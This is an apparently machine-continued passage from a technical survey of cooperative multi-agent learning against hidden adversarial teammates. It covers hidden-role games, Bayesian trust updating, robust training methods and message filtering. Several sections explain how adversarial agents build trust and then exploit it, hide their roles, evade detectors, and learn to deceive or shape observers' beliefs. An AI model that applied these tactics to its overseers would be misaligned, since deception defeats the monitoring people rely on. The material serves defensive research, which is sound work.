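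Honest senders can also be wrong. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies a decision-maker who hears from $n$ experts, of whom $k$ are adversaries who know the truth and can collude. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in ways the decision-maker doesn't know. The aim is to keep the average absolute error close to that of someone who knows which experts are honest and how their errors correlate. When adversaries are a small enough share of the experts, the best rule is to discard the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and average the rest. With three senders, two possible reports and one adversary, this rule is the majority vote. The extra error from adversaries depends on their share of the group, not on the group's size.

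The majority vote fails when each sender holds a different piece of the answer. Suppose the prize is in one of eight boxes, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and each of three senders sees a different digit of the box's number. One sender, equally likely to be any of the three, is an adversary. Only one sender sees each digit, so the receiver can't take a majority vote on any of them.

A listener who believes all three reports loses every time, because the adversary can always give the wrong digit. A listener who knows that one sender is an adversary, but not which one, can infer that the prize is in the reported box or one of the three boxes that differ from it by one digit. If it picks one of these four at random, it wins a quarter of the time, whatever the adversary does. The adversary can prevent it from doing better by lying three quarters of the time, which makes all four boxes equally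 likely. A listener who knows which sender is the adversary has two reliable digits, so it can guess the third and win half the time.

Identifying the adversary doesn't supply the information it holds, however. Suppose there are only two doors again, and the prize is behind the left one when the three digits add up to an even number. The listener then needs all three digits, so it can only guess even if it knows which sender to disregard.

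Guo and Kong prove a more general result. Suppose one expert knows the answer, the other honest experts know nothing, and the decision-maker cannot tell them apart. With two possible answers, a single adversary that claims to know the opposite makes all the reports useless, however many honest experts there are. With $m$ possible answers, it takes $m-1$ adversaries, one for each wrong answer. The beacon search task has the same weakness, because usually only one honest robot can see the beacon, and a single false "here" can contradict it.

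### Hidden-role games

In the games so far, the listener acted alone and the honest senders had no decisions to make. In a real team, everyone sends, listens and acts, and the honest members have to work out who else is honest while playing. In *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave what they describe as the first rigorous definition of equilibrium for this situation. A hidden-role game randomly divides the players into a good team and an adversarial team with exactly opposite payoffs. The adversaries know who is on which team, but the good players generally do not. Mafia (or Werewolf) is a familiar example.

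The definition starts by splitting each player $i$ into two, $i^+$ and $i^-$. The first decides what player $i$ does when $i$ is good, and the second decides when $i$ is an adversary. Both act and send messages under the same name, so the others see what player 3 did but not which of the two chose it. This turns the hidden-role game into a contest between two fixed teams. Its value for the good team is

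$$\max_{x}\ \min_{y}\ u(x,y),$$

where $x$ contains a strategy for every $i^+$, $y$ contains a strategy for every $i^-$, and $u$ is the good team's expected payoff. The good team chooses first, and the adversaries pick the reply that hurts it most, knowing its strategy in full. A hidden-role equilibrium is a good-team strategy that achieves the maximum, which is also how the two-door calculation arrived at $\max(1-q, 1/2)$.

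An ordinary Nash equilibrium would not be enough, because it only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A team stuck in babbling meets that requirement, even though its members could do better by changing their strategies together.

The order in which the two sides choose their strategies matters a good deal. If the adversaries chose first, the good players could agree on a long random password that no adversary knew and announce it in the first round, which would reveal both teams. In the two-door game at $q = 0.3$, this would raise the listener's value from 0.70 to 0.85. Carminati and colleagues prove that this always happens with private channels, so the game would no longer have hidden roles. The pessimistic order, in which the adversaries choose second, also fits some of the attacks on learned teams. A self-interested agent that trains for millions of steps against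 fixed teammates learns a lot about their strategy, and an adversary that took over a trained robot would probably get the password too.

Even a small shared secret can decide a game. In an example from Carminati and colleagues, three players each receive a private card, two good and one adversarial. After some discussion they vote for a player, whose team wins. The good team can win at most two thirds of the time, because the adversary says whatever a good player would say. If the two good cards have different colours, however, the good team wins every time. The good players announce their colours, and the adversary must either repeat one of them or give itself away. The good players then elect someone whose colour nobody else claimed.

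### Private channels and the adversaries' share

A public message reaches the adversaries as well as the good players. In another example, five players, one of them an adversary, each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The good team wins only if all five choices match, including the adversary's. Without communication, the good team can win with probability at most 1/16. Public discussion doesn't improve on this, because the adversary listens until the end, works out which choice the others are more likely to make and makes the opposite one.

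With private channels the value rises to 1/6. A trusted mediator can achieve this by privately sending each player a recommended choice, picking at random from the twelve patterns in which at most one recommendation differs from the rest. An adversary that receives a 0 faces six equally likely cases. In four of them exactly one of the good players has a 1, so the team has already failed. In the fifth everyone else has 0, and in the sixth everyone else has 1. The adversary can spoil either of these two but not both, so the team wins one time in six. The mediator sometimes makes the good players disagree so that the adversary can't tell what they will do.

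A team rarely has a mediator whom everyone can trust, but it can often simulate one with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols in which players jointly compute something while each learns only its own part of the result. Carminati and colleagues show that a team with private channels can do as well this way as with a real mediator, up to a tiny error, as long as adversaries make up less than half of the players. The good players report what they have observed, the simulated mediator sends each player a recommendation without knowing who is good, and the good players follow theirs. Adversaries can still lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a good player might have sent.

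These conditions also determine how hard it is to compute the good team's best strategy. For a fixed number of players, Carminati and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, provided that there are private channels, the adversaries are a strict minority and a single controller directs them all. If only public messages are available, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This holds even for two good players against one adversary whose identity everybody knows, so the difficulty comes from coordinating through messages that the adversary also receives, not from the hidden roles. The problem is also hard if there are private channels but the adversaries act separately. The case of private channels and coordinated adversaries who are not a minority remains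 open.

Hidden roles can lower the good team's value by a factor of at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely division into teams, provided that the good team is a majority and its payoffs are never negative. This is because the good players can agree beforehand to assume the most likely division, and whenever they are right, they play as well as if the roles were public. If all divisions of $n$ players with $k$ adversaries are equally likely, this bound is $\binom{n}{k}$. For the three robots in the search task, it is 3. Their success rate with an identified adversary was three quarters, so hidden roles cannot reduce it below one quarter.

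### The value of Avalon

Carminati and colleagues applied their method to The Resistance: Avalon, a board game in which leaders propose players for missions and everyone votes on the proposals. An adversary who goes on a mission can make it fail, and the good team needs three successful missions. Some versions add Merlin, a good player who knows who the adversaries are. The adversaries can then also win by guessing at the end who Merlin is. A version may also make one of the adversaries Mordred, whom Merlin cannot identify. The table below gives the good team's probability of winning when both sides play optimally, for two sizes of the game. Both sizes have two adversaries.

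| Special roles | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and one Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |

The good team would always win if roles were public. Hiding them divides its chance of winning by about 3.3 in the plain five-player game, well below the worst possible factor of 10. Adding Merlin more than doubles the good team's chances, even though he has to disguise what he knows. A team can therefore gain a lot when just one member has identified the adversaries, but it loses much of that gain if that member misses one.

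In the last row, Merlin can see neither adversary, so he knows nothing useful but is still a target. If the adversaries guessed at random among the three good players, his presence would reduce the five-player value from 0.30 to 0.20. The actual value is 0.278. Carminati and colleagues attribute the difference to the coloured cards, since Merlin's card is distinguishable from the others.

The good team does better with six players than with five in every version, as expected when the adversaries' share falls from two fifths to one third. That drop may not be the only cause, because the number of players on each mission also depends on the size of the game.

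### What learning agents lack

The calculations behind these values assume that the team knows how likely each arrangement of adversaries is, which is rarely true of trained agents. A trained policy reflects these probabilities only to the extent that its training included adversaries at a realistic rate. A team trained only with honest members has in effect learned $q = 0$.

The values are also those of the best joint strategy, which learning may not find. Gradient descent-ascent is a learning method in which each side repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that improves its own payoff. *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) constructs a family of games between two teams in which this method and three related ones are unstable at the Nash equilibria, so the strategies move away from an equilibrium even if they start close to it. This rules out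 a general guarantee that these methods converge to an equilibrium, although a particular team might still learn well in a particular task.

The channel is a third difficulty. Carminati and colleagues assume that every message arrives on time and identifies its sender. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents receive only the sum of their neighbours' messages, without names. They could not reliably carry out even the majority vote, because one sender could outweigh two others by sending large enough numbers. Private channels are less of an obstacle, because agents with limited computing power can create them over a public channel with ordinary encryption. But a designer would have to build in the encryption and the simulated mediator, since agents seem unlikely to discover cryptography by trial and error.

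It is safer to wrongly assume that the adversary is perfect and fully informed. If the real adversary is weaker, or merely self-interested, the guaranteed value still holds, though the team may have been more cautious than it needed to be.

### Hidden adversaries among people

People also can use a channel they share with adversaries without computing equilibria. In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018) recruited 556 people online to play 1,080 games in groups. Twenty players in each game had 60 seconds to agree on red or green, and each could see only the choices of their neighbours in a network. They earned a bonus if all twenty agreed. Each game also had zero, two or five adversaries, who earned a larger bonus if the twenty failed. Nobody could see who the adversaries were, including the other adversaries, and the players were not told how many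 there were. This is close to the present condition, with $q$ unknown.

In half of the experimental conditions, players could send text messages to their neighbours. Messages raised the rate of agreement by a relative 23.5% without adversaries, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five. So messages helped the honest players more as the number of adversaries grew. The two-door game suggests that messages stayed useful because even five adversaries made up only 20% of the 25 players.

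Some players were visible, meaning that their neighbours knew them to be loyal. Overall, visible players made almost no difference, except in games with five adversaries and messages, where having at least two was significantly better than having none ($p < 0.05$). That is one positive result among several comparisons, so it may be chance. It would make sense, though, if knowing whom to trust matters mainly when that person can tell you something and there are many others to doubt.

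Adversaries sent surprisingly few messages, an average of 3.9 per game, while ordinary players sent 20.6, or about one every three seconds. The adversaries' messages were more likely to recommend a colour (53%, against 45% for all players) or to describe what their neighbours had chosen (15%, against 12%). Adversaries were also more likely than other players to recommend the colour that most of their neighbours had not chosen, but this difference disappeared when the majority was larger than three neighbours. Their descriptions were less accurate, off by 0.5 on a measure that adjusts for the number of neighbours, compared with 0.3 for ordinary players and 0.4 for visible players, who were known to be loyal. A listener therefore could not have inferred much about a sender's loyalty from a single inaccurate description.

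Hajaj and colleagues suggest that the adversaries held back to avoid discovery, but allow that they may have been reluctant to harm so many others or not very good at it. Their low number of messages is weak evidence of concealment, because visible players, who had nothing to hide, sent only 5.6. The mildness of their lies is stronger evidence. In a single round of the two-door game with $q = 0.2$, an adversary should lie every time. Restraint helps the adversary only if there are further rounds in which the listener remembers what the sender said before. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this situation, in which a sender whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by being accurate for a while and may later benefit from exploiting that reputation.

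## Working out which teammate is the adversary

A listener that finds out whether earlier messages were true can use that record to judge how likely each sender is to be the adversary. If it knows how often honest senders and adversaries send false messages, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each message should change its belief.

### Lies, mistakes and credit

Suppose a robot has three teammates and knows that exactly one is an adversary, but not which. Each teammate starts with a probability of 1/3. An honest sender is wrong in 5% of its reports, while an adversary lies in 80% of them and tells the truth in the rest. If teammate A's first report turns out to be false, the robot's belief that A is the adversary rises to

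$$P(\text{adversary} \mid \text{false}) = \frac{\frac13 \times 0.80}{\frac13 \times 0.80 + \frac23 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89 .$$

If the report turns out to be true, the same calculation with 0.20 and 0.95 gives 9.5%.

Odds make a longer record of reports easier to follow. The odds that A is the adversary start at 1 to 2. Each false report multiplies them by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each true report multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. After three true reports, the robot's belief that A is the adversary is below 0.5%. If the fourth report is false, the belief rises only to about 7%, and the robot should still act on A's next report, which has a 90% chance of being true. A second false report in a row raises the belief to 54%, and a third raises it to 95%.

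An adversary can therefore gain trust with three true reports about unimportant searches, then exploit it by lying about an important one. This is a numerical example of the sender's behavior in Sobel's model of credibility.

The adversary can also keep lying indefinitely if it lies less often than the robot expects. Fewer than two true reports cancel the effect of one false report, so a sender that lies in less than about 36% of its reports will look more and more honest over a long run. The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of how adversaries behave is wrong.

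Often nobody finds out which reports were true. Suppose A and B each report on the same two doors and contradict each other. The probability of a contradiction is 77% if either of them is the adversary, but only 9.5% if the adversary is the third teammate, C. The robot's belief that a teammate is the adversary rises from 33% to 47% for both A and B, and falls to 6% for C. The robot can nearly rule out C, but it still can't tell which of A and B is the adversary. To make this inference, it has to know who sent each report, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents did not know this.

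### Planning before and after beliefs form

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained teams to form beliefs about which teammate, if any, is an adversary and to act on them. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a faulty component that may do anything. At the start of each episode, a random draw gives every agent a hidden type, either cooperative or adversarial. At most one agent is adversarial, and the types stay fixed until the episode ends. An adversarial policy chooses that agent's actions to minimise the team's reward. The other agents don't know whether there is an adversary or who it is, so they may suspect a teammate when everyone is cooperative.

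Let $\theta$ be the list of types, $H$ the history an agent has observed, and $V_\theta$ the team's expected reward when the types are $\theta$. Li and colleagues compare two things a team could aim for:

$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{ex interim:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big].$$

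Here $\pi$ is the team's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the adversary's. The ex ante team weights the possible types by their fixed prior probabilities, while the ex interim team weights them by its current belief. Each solution is an equilibrium in which the adversary does as much harm as it can, as in the hidden-role equilibrium of Carminati and colleagues.

For example, a robot can either lift a beacon with teammate A, for a reward of 1 if A is honest and 0 if A is the adversary, or do a smaller job alone for a reward of 0.6. With only the prior, it should always rely on A, for an expected reward of 0.667. If it has already checked one report from A, its expected reward rises to 0.813. The report is true with probability 0.7, in which case relying on A has an expected reward of 0.905, and false with probability 0.3, in which case the robot works alone. This check brings the expected reward most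 of the way to the 0.867 the robot would get if it knew A's type.

This gain depends on the adversary lying 80% of the time. If the adversary told the truth in that first report to keep the robot's trust, the robot would always rely on it and would abandon only honest teammates that had made a mistake. The robot's expected reward would then be 0.653, slightly less than if it had ignored the evidence. The formulas take the minimum over $\hat\pi$ because the team has to prepare for an adversary that responds to how the team forms its beliefs.

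Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst-case adversary. The proof requires a non-zero prior for every type and relies on beliefs converging to the truth. An adversary can delay that convergence by behaving honestly for a while, and the episode may end before it happens.

### A learned belief

A deployed agent cannot do exact Bayesian updating, because it would need its teammates' policies, including the adversary's. In EIR-MAPPO, Li and colleagues' method, a neural network with a memory estimates the agent's belief about its teammates' types from the agent's observations. The true types are available in simulation, so training can correct these estimates directly. The policy takes the estimated belief as an extra input.

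Half of the training episodes have no adversary. In the other half, each agent is equally likely to be the adversary. The adversary's policy trains alongside the team's but updates five or ten times as often, so the team always faces an adversary that has nearly adapted to its current policy. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process converges to an ex interim equilibrium, assuming that a globally stable equilibrium exists. This assumption is strong, because similar methods are unstable at the equilibria of some two-team games.

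They tested the method on three tasks:

- a game of 100 rounds in which two agents should choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other;
- a foraging task in which agents must combine their strength to collect food;
- a StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three, with one of the four under the adversary's control.

EIR-MAPPO was tested by freezing the team's policies after training and then training a new adversary against them, once for each position in the team and for each of five training runs. This is a harder test than reusing the adversary from the team's training. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest reward achievable under attack in all three tasks (50 in the matching game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft). When every teammate was honest, its reward was on a par with that of MAPPO, the standard method on which it builds. Over a wider range of problems,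 including distorted observations and teammates that acted at random, its average reward exceeded that of the other methods by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

They also trained a team that received the true types as an input. Against the newly trained adversaries, EIR-MAPPO did as well as this team without being given the types. Either its agents identified the adversary quickly, or knowing which agent it was did not help much in these tasks. In the matching game, for example, an agent facing an adversary can do no better than choose at random, and it may do this without being very sure of its partner's type.

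EIR-MAPPO's gain over EAR-MAPPO, the ex ante version, may come partly from memory rather than beliefs. In the published settings, both versions use a policy network without memory, and only EIR-MAPPO adds a belief network with memory. An agent without memory can't use a teammate's earlier actions, regardless of its training objective. In theory, a policy with access to the whole history would not need a separate belief, because the history already contains all the evidence. Testing a version with memory but no explicit belief would have shown how much the belief itself contributes.

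### From actions to messages

None of these tasks has a message channel, so the adversary acts only through its agent's movements and other actions. Adding one would require little formal change. Foerster and colleagues already modelled messages as extra actions, so an adversarial policy could choose false reports the same way it chooses moves.

The adversary also misled its teammates through its movements, which is close to lying. It could not shoot them in StarCraft, and Li and colleagues switched off collisions in the foraging task so it could not block them. It could only withhold its help and influence how others responded to its movements. In one StarCraft battle, an adversary moved downwards and drew two soldiers trained with an older method away from the fight, leaving a third to face three opponents alone. In another, an adversary advanced as if to help, and two damaged soldiers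 from the EAR-MAPPO team fell back, which left a weaker teammate exposed. Both manoeuvres worked because teammates treated a movement as information about what the agent would do next.

False messages can be harder to detect than unhelpful movements. A soldier that walks away from a battle has visibly failed to help, but a robot that falsely reports an empty room may not be caught until somebody looks inside. A belief network can learn to compare reports with later observations only if agents get to make those observations. An adversary can also send false messages without neglecting its other work, so it can do its share of the lifting to look honest and lie only when a lie matters.

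If the agents have learned their own protocol, the belief network may learn to recognize an accidental difference between honest and adversarial messages, such as an unusual range of numbers. The self-interested agent's messages in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments probably had such differences. A new adversary's messages might not have them, so high accuracy against the adversary used in training would be weak evidence that the network can detect lies.

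### Adversaries that are not the worst case

Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, object that preparing for the worst case leaves a team unprepared for other cases. An agent that malfunctions or pursues its own goal may behave unlike the most harmful adversary, so the best response to that adversary can work poorly against such an agent. They also doubt that training finds the worst case, because it can settle on an adversary that is only locally the most harmful. The team may then overfit to that adversary's behavior.

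The robot that expected adversaries to lie 80% of the time has this problem. Suppose A is an adversary that lies in 30% of its reports, and three of its first ten reports are false. The robot's belief that A is the adversary falls from 33% to about 4%. If the robot had instead split the initial 33% equally between two kinds of adversary, one lying 80% of the time and the other 30%, the same ten reports would have raised its belief to 86%, with nearly all of that on the second kind.

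Kazari and Dán give the team several kinds of adversary to consider, which they sort by severity. They first train an ordinary cooperative team as a reference. The severity of an adversary is

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's return when everyone cooperates, $V_{\min}$ is its return with the most harmful adversary in a given place, and $V$ is its return with the adversary in question. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal levels, usually four. In a StarCraft battle with five agents, $V_{\max}$ was 15.3 and $V_{\min}$ was 4, so the mildest level covers adversaries that cost the reference team up to about 2.8 points.

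BATPAL trains one adversary for each severity level. Each adversary must keep its harm to a reference team within a permitted range while doing as much harm as it can to the team in training, so it collects experience with both teams. If its harm to the reference team falls outside the range, training corrects that first. As in EIR-MAPPO, a network with memory estimates a belief, but this belief covers both which agent is the adversary and how severe it is.

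A severity label is useful only if adversaries at different levels behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove a lower bound on the difference between two adversaries' behaviour. The bound grows with the square of the difference in the harm they do to the reference team, but it is weak at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, two adversaries whose effects on the team's return differ by 10 points need to differ by only 0.005 on the proof's measure of behaviour.

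They have another guarantee concerning regret, which is how much less a team earns than the best possible response to that adversary would have earned. For a policy trained specifically for level $k$ out of $K$, the regret against any adversary at that level is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min}).$$

With four levels, a team that has prepared for the mildest adversaries loses at most a quarter of the full range. The guarantee assumes that agents can observe the whole state and the team is using the policy for the correct level, so it doesn't include what the team loses while working out which level applies.

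### How well the wider preparation worked

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL with three kinds of adversary that none of the methods had trained against. ACT minimises the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to avoid detection, and DYN-2 puts more weight on behaving normally. The table shows the share of battles won in the five-agent StarCraft task. The last column gives the results for a team that knew the adversary's type and had trained against that adversary.

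| Adversary | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | BATPAL | Type known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| ACT | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

BATPAL beat EIR-MAPPO against all three unfamiliar adversaries in this task and in three others: foraging, a navigation task and a larger StarCraft battle. In eleven of these twelve comparisons, it also beat every other method tested except the team that knew the type. When there was no adversary, BATPAL did not lose performance, but EIR-MAPPO scored only 0.59 on a normalised scale in foraging, compared with 0.97 for MAPPO. Li and colleagues reported a different result for their own, smaller foraging task.

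The gap between BATPAL and the last column is smallest for ACT and largest for DYN-1. This fits the idea that an adversary that hides is harder to respond to, but DYN-2 hides more than DYN-1 and has a smaller gap. Part of the gap must also come from practice, because the team in the last column had trained against the adversary it faced.

Kazari and Dán also trained a version of BATPAL that received the adversary's true type in place of the learned belief. Against unfamiliar adversaries, it did worse than ordinary BATPAL in five of six comparisons. In the five-agent battle, its win rate against ACT was 0.34, compared with 0.72 with the learned belief and 0.33 with no belief. Their explanation is that the type describes how severe an attack is, not what the adversary does. A team that has seen only one adversary labelled "severity 4" may learn to respond to that adversary's habits whenever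 it receives the label. A learned belief can instead shift during the episode as the unfamiliar adversary behaves more like one training adversary or another. The belief network is also the only part with a memory, as in EIR-MAPPO, so the version that received the true type had no record of the adversary's past behaviour.

A trained team will therefore not necessarily do better in the identified condition than in the present condition. An ideal player could work out the best response to an accurate label, but a trained network has only the responses it learned in training.

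The results also depend, unevenly, on the number of severity levels. With three levels instead of four, BATPAL's win rate against ACT in the five-agent battle fell from 72% to 16%, below EIR-MAPPO's 35% with a single kind of adversary. Three levels also did worse than EIR-MAPPO against DYN-1. With five levels, BATPAL won 79% of the time against ACT. The published comparison doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the 16% could reflect one poor run or a real need for finer levels. In a battle with eleven agents, BATPAL won 29% of the time against the adversary trained against EIR-MAPPO, while EIR-MAPPO won 51% against the same adversary.

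Having more adversaries remains a problem. For the larger battle, Kazari and Dán also trained a version of BATPAL with three of the ten agents under one attacker's control. When the attacker controlled only two agents in the test, this version won 32% of the time against ACT, and the other two methods won 24% and 6%. When the attacker controlled three, none of the methods won. A belief must also cover more possibilities, because with ten agents there are 10 ways to choose one adversary and 120 ways to choose three.

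### Rewarding an adversary for false beliefs

These adversaries could influence the team's beliefs, but they earned no reward for doing so. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) added such a reward. In its game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers must find one another and drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. A red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and a neutral green soldier earns points by cutting down trees. The blue soldiers can't see which team anyone else is on, but they can recognise individuals and remember what each has done. Players can't send messages, so the only evidence of a soldier's team is how it moves, shoots and harvests.

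The red soldier's bonus depends on how much an action would reveal to an observer who used Bayes' rule:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}, \qquad \text{bonus} = -\log \rho .$$

The numerator is the probability that a red soldier would take action $a$ in situation $h$. The denominator is the probability that a soldier of unknown role $z$ would take it, given the observer's current belief $P(z)$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the action makes the observer less likely to think the soldier is red, and the bonus is positive. The observer's view is limited too, so the red soldier has to estimate the situation as the observer thinks the red soldier sees it. For example, shooting towards the general looks suspicious only to an observer who knows the general is there.

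This bonus can reward an adversary for sending a true message. In the first example, the adversary tells the truth with probability 0.20, while a sender of unknown type does so with probability 0.70. A true report would give the adversary a bonus of 1.25, and a lie would give it a penalty of 0.98. If the robot already knew that A was the adversary, $\rho$ would be 1 and the bonus would be zero for either report. The bonus only rewards hiding a role, so an adversary that followed it alone would build up trust and never exploit it. Aitchison and colleagues kept the bonus to about a quarter of the red soldier's total reward so that the soldier would still try to win.

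Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without. When red had no bonus, blue assigned an average probability of 0.707 to players' true roles. With the bonus, this fell to 0.617. They calculate that a blue soldier who knew only its own role and the number of players in each role would score 0.659, and conclude that deception left blue worse off than having no observations.

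The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The 95% margin on 0.617 is plus or minus 0.08, a range that includes 0.659 and overlaps with the range for the honest case. The figure for counting is also hard to reproduce. The averages are geometric, and if a blue soldier gives each of the other five players a 60% chance of being blue and a 20% chance each of being red or green, the geometric average over all six players is about 0.45. By that calculation, even the deceived blue team did better than counting. The result suggests that a red soldier can make roles harder to infer, but not that its deception made observation worse than useless.

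The false beliefs did not do blue much harm either. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 means that blue rescued the general and 10 means that red killed him. Blue was slower to learn a winning strategy but ended up equally successful. One likely reason is that the network that predicted roles was part of a separate module used to calculate the bonus, while blue's policy had its own network. The policy could have learned to handle a suspicious soldier correctly even while the other network misjudged that soldier's role, so a study that measures beliefs also needs to show that they affect what the agents do.

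Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role, even though hiding seems useful. The neutral green soldier did learn to mislead. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to stop looking green to avoid being shot by blue. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent also learned to mislead without a bonus, but it was trained with gradients passed through the communication channel, which carried information about how each teammate would react.

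### Deduction and longer plans

Limited vision makes this harder than working out roles in Avalon, where players see almost everything except the roles themselves and who sabotaged a mission. The 2019 paper *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, by Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, presents DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon. Aitchison and colleagues describe it as combining deduction about roles with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that plays a game many times and shifts towards choices that would have done better.

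Players can learn a lot by deduction alone. With two adversaries among five players, there are ten possible pairs. If a mission of two players fails, at least one of them is an adversary, which rules out the three pairs made up of the other players. If the remaining seven pairs are equally likely, the chance of being an adversary rises from 40% to 57% for each member of the mission and falls to 29% for each of the other players. A successful mission rules out nothing, because an adversary may have let it succeed. To learn from a success, a player must estimate how often adversaries do this, and an adversary can exploit that estimate in the same way as the robot's 80%.

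An adversary that holds back is planning several steps ahead. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, criticise the bonus for hiding a role because it scores every step separately and always pushes in the same direction. In their alternative, D-BOS, an agent predicts how an observer's belief will change over several steps and learns which beliefs lead to a high reward in the task itself. Each prediction is an application of Bayes' rule,

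$$\mathbf{b}_{t+1} = \text{softmax}(\boldsymbol{\ell}_t + \log \mathbf{b}_t),$$

where $\mathbf{b}_t$ lists the observer's probabilities for the agent's possible roles and $\boldsymbol{\ell}_t$ lists the log-probability of the agent's action under each of them. The softmax turns the sums back into probabilities that add up to one.

Every step of this calculation is smooth, so training can compute how a small change in the agent's policy would change the observer's belief several steps later. The gradient passes through an estimate of the teammates' beliefs, so it doesn't require access to their networks, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's did. It does require a good model of how teammates interpret actions, and any error in that model carries forward from one predicted belief to the next. Sane and colleagues report that D-BOS outperformed training both with and without the concealment bonus in hidden-role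 games, with the largest gains where agents' interests partly conflict and partly overlap.

An honest agent can use the same method to make its role easier to recognise. In a game such as Avalon, it may need to reveal itself to allies while hiding from adversaries, so D-BOS can keep a separate estimate of each observer's belief. The method assumes that observers hold something like Bayesian beliefs and act on them, which a trained network may not do. Even with better planning, honest agents can't stop an adversary from copying any sign of honesty that is easy to produce. For example, an adversary loses nothing by reporting truthfully on an unimportant search.

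## Scoring a sender's trustworthiness from its messages and actions

An adversary can appear honest by reporting truthfully on an unimportant search, so a receiver needs evidence of honesty that is harder to fake. It can check whether a message agrees with other agents' reports and the receiver's own observations, and whether the sender then acts as the message implies. Either check can produce a numerical trust score. Some of these methods don't need examples of adversaries in training, unlike the belief networks of Li and colleagues and of Kazari and Dán.

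### Comparing reports from neighbours

Robots close together see overlapping or related parts of the world, so their honest reports should agree. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses this idea to filter learned messages. Each message encodes the sender's current observation as a list of estimated features, each with an uncertainty. The receiver also knows each neighbour's relative position. A Gaussian process, a probability model in which the correlation between two values depends on where they come from, describes how strongly the messages should agree. It learns this from honest observations alone.

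The receiver considers three explanations for each message:

- *truth*: the features agree with those of truthful neighbours as well as their positions imply;
- *plausible lie*: the message describes a scene that could exist, but it is unrelated to the sender's surroundings;
- *implausible lie*: the message describes something that honest agents hardly ever see.

A hypothesis $h$ assigns one of these explanations to every neighbour. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each hypothesis, then adds up the probabilities of those in which sender $j$ is truthful:

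$$c_i(j) = \sum_{h:\ j\ \text{truthful}} P(h \mid \text{messages, positions}).$$

Receiver $i$ multiplies the sender's message by this confidence before adding it to the total on which $i$ acts. The message has its usual effect when the confidence is 1 and no effect when it is 0.

Suppose a message is a single number that follows a standard normal distribution across scenes. The receiver's own number is 1, and a neighbour reports −1. Before the message arrives, the receiver assumes a 90% chance that the neighbour is truthful and a 10% chance that it tells a plausible lie. If the two agents are close enough that their numbers should have a correlation of 0.9, the receiver's confidence that the neighbour is truthful falls to 0.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 79%. If they are too far apart for any correlation, it stays at 90%, because truth and a plausible lie then predict the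 same range of reports. The filter is therefore effective when agents see related things, but nearly useless for checking a report about something only the sender can see.

The agents are in the present condition and do not know what the adversary wants, but the designer gives the filter a prior probability of lying and a maximum number of adversaries. Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter with four kinds of sender. A *faulty* sender has no goal. A *naive* sender has learned to manipulate the team but doesn't know about the filter. A *cautious* sender suspects a filter and keeps its messages within the normal range. An *omniscient* sender has trained directly against the filter.

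In the first experiment, six agents each saw a 9-by-9-pixel patch of a small photograph and had to decide whether the photograph showed an aeroplane or a car. The table gives their accuracy. The middle row is for a simpler defence that rejects messages whose numbers are too large.

| Defence | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.742 | 0.502 | 0.549 | 0.502 |
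| Size limit | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.563 | – |
| Gaussian process filter | 0.762 | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.735 | 0.635 |

Without a defence, the omniscient adversary is the same as the naive one, since it has no filter to evade. A size limit stops the naive adversary but does almost nothing against the cautious one, whose messages each look normal on their own. The Gaussian process filter stops both because it compares messages with one another.

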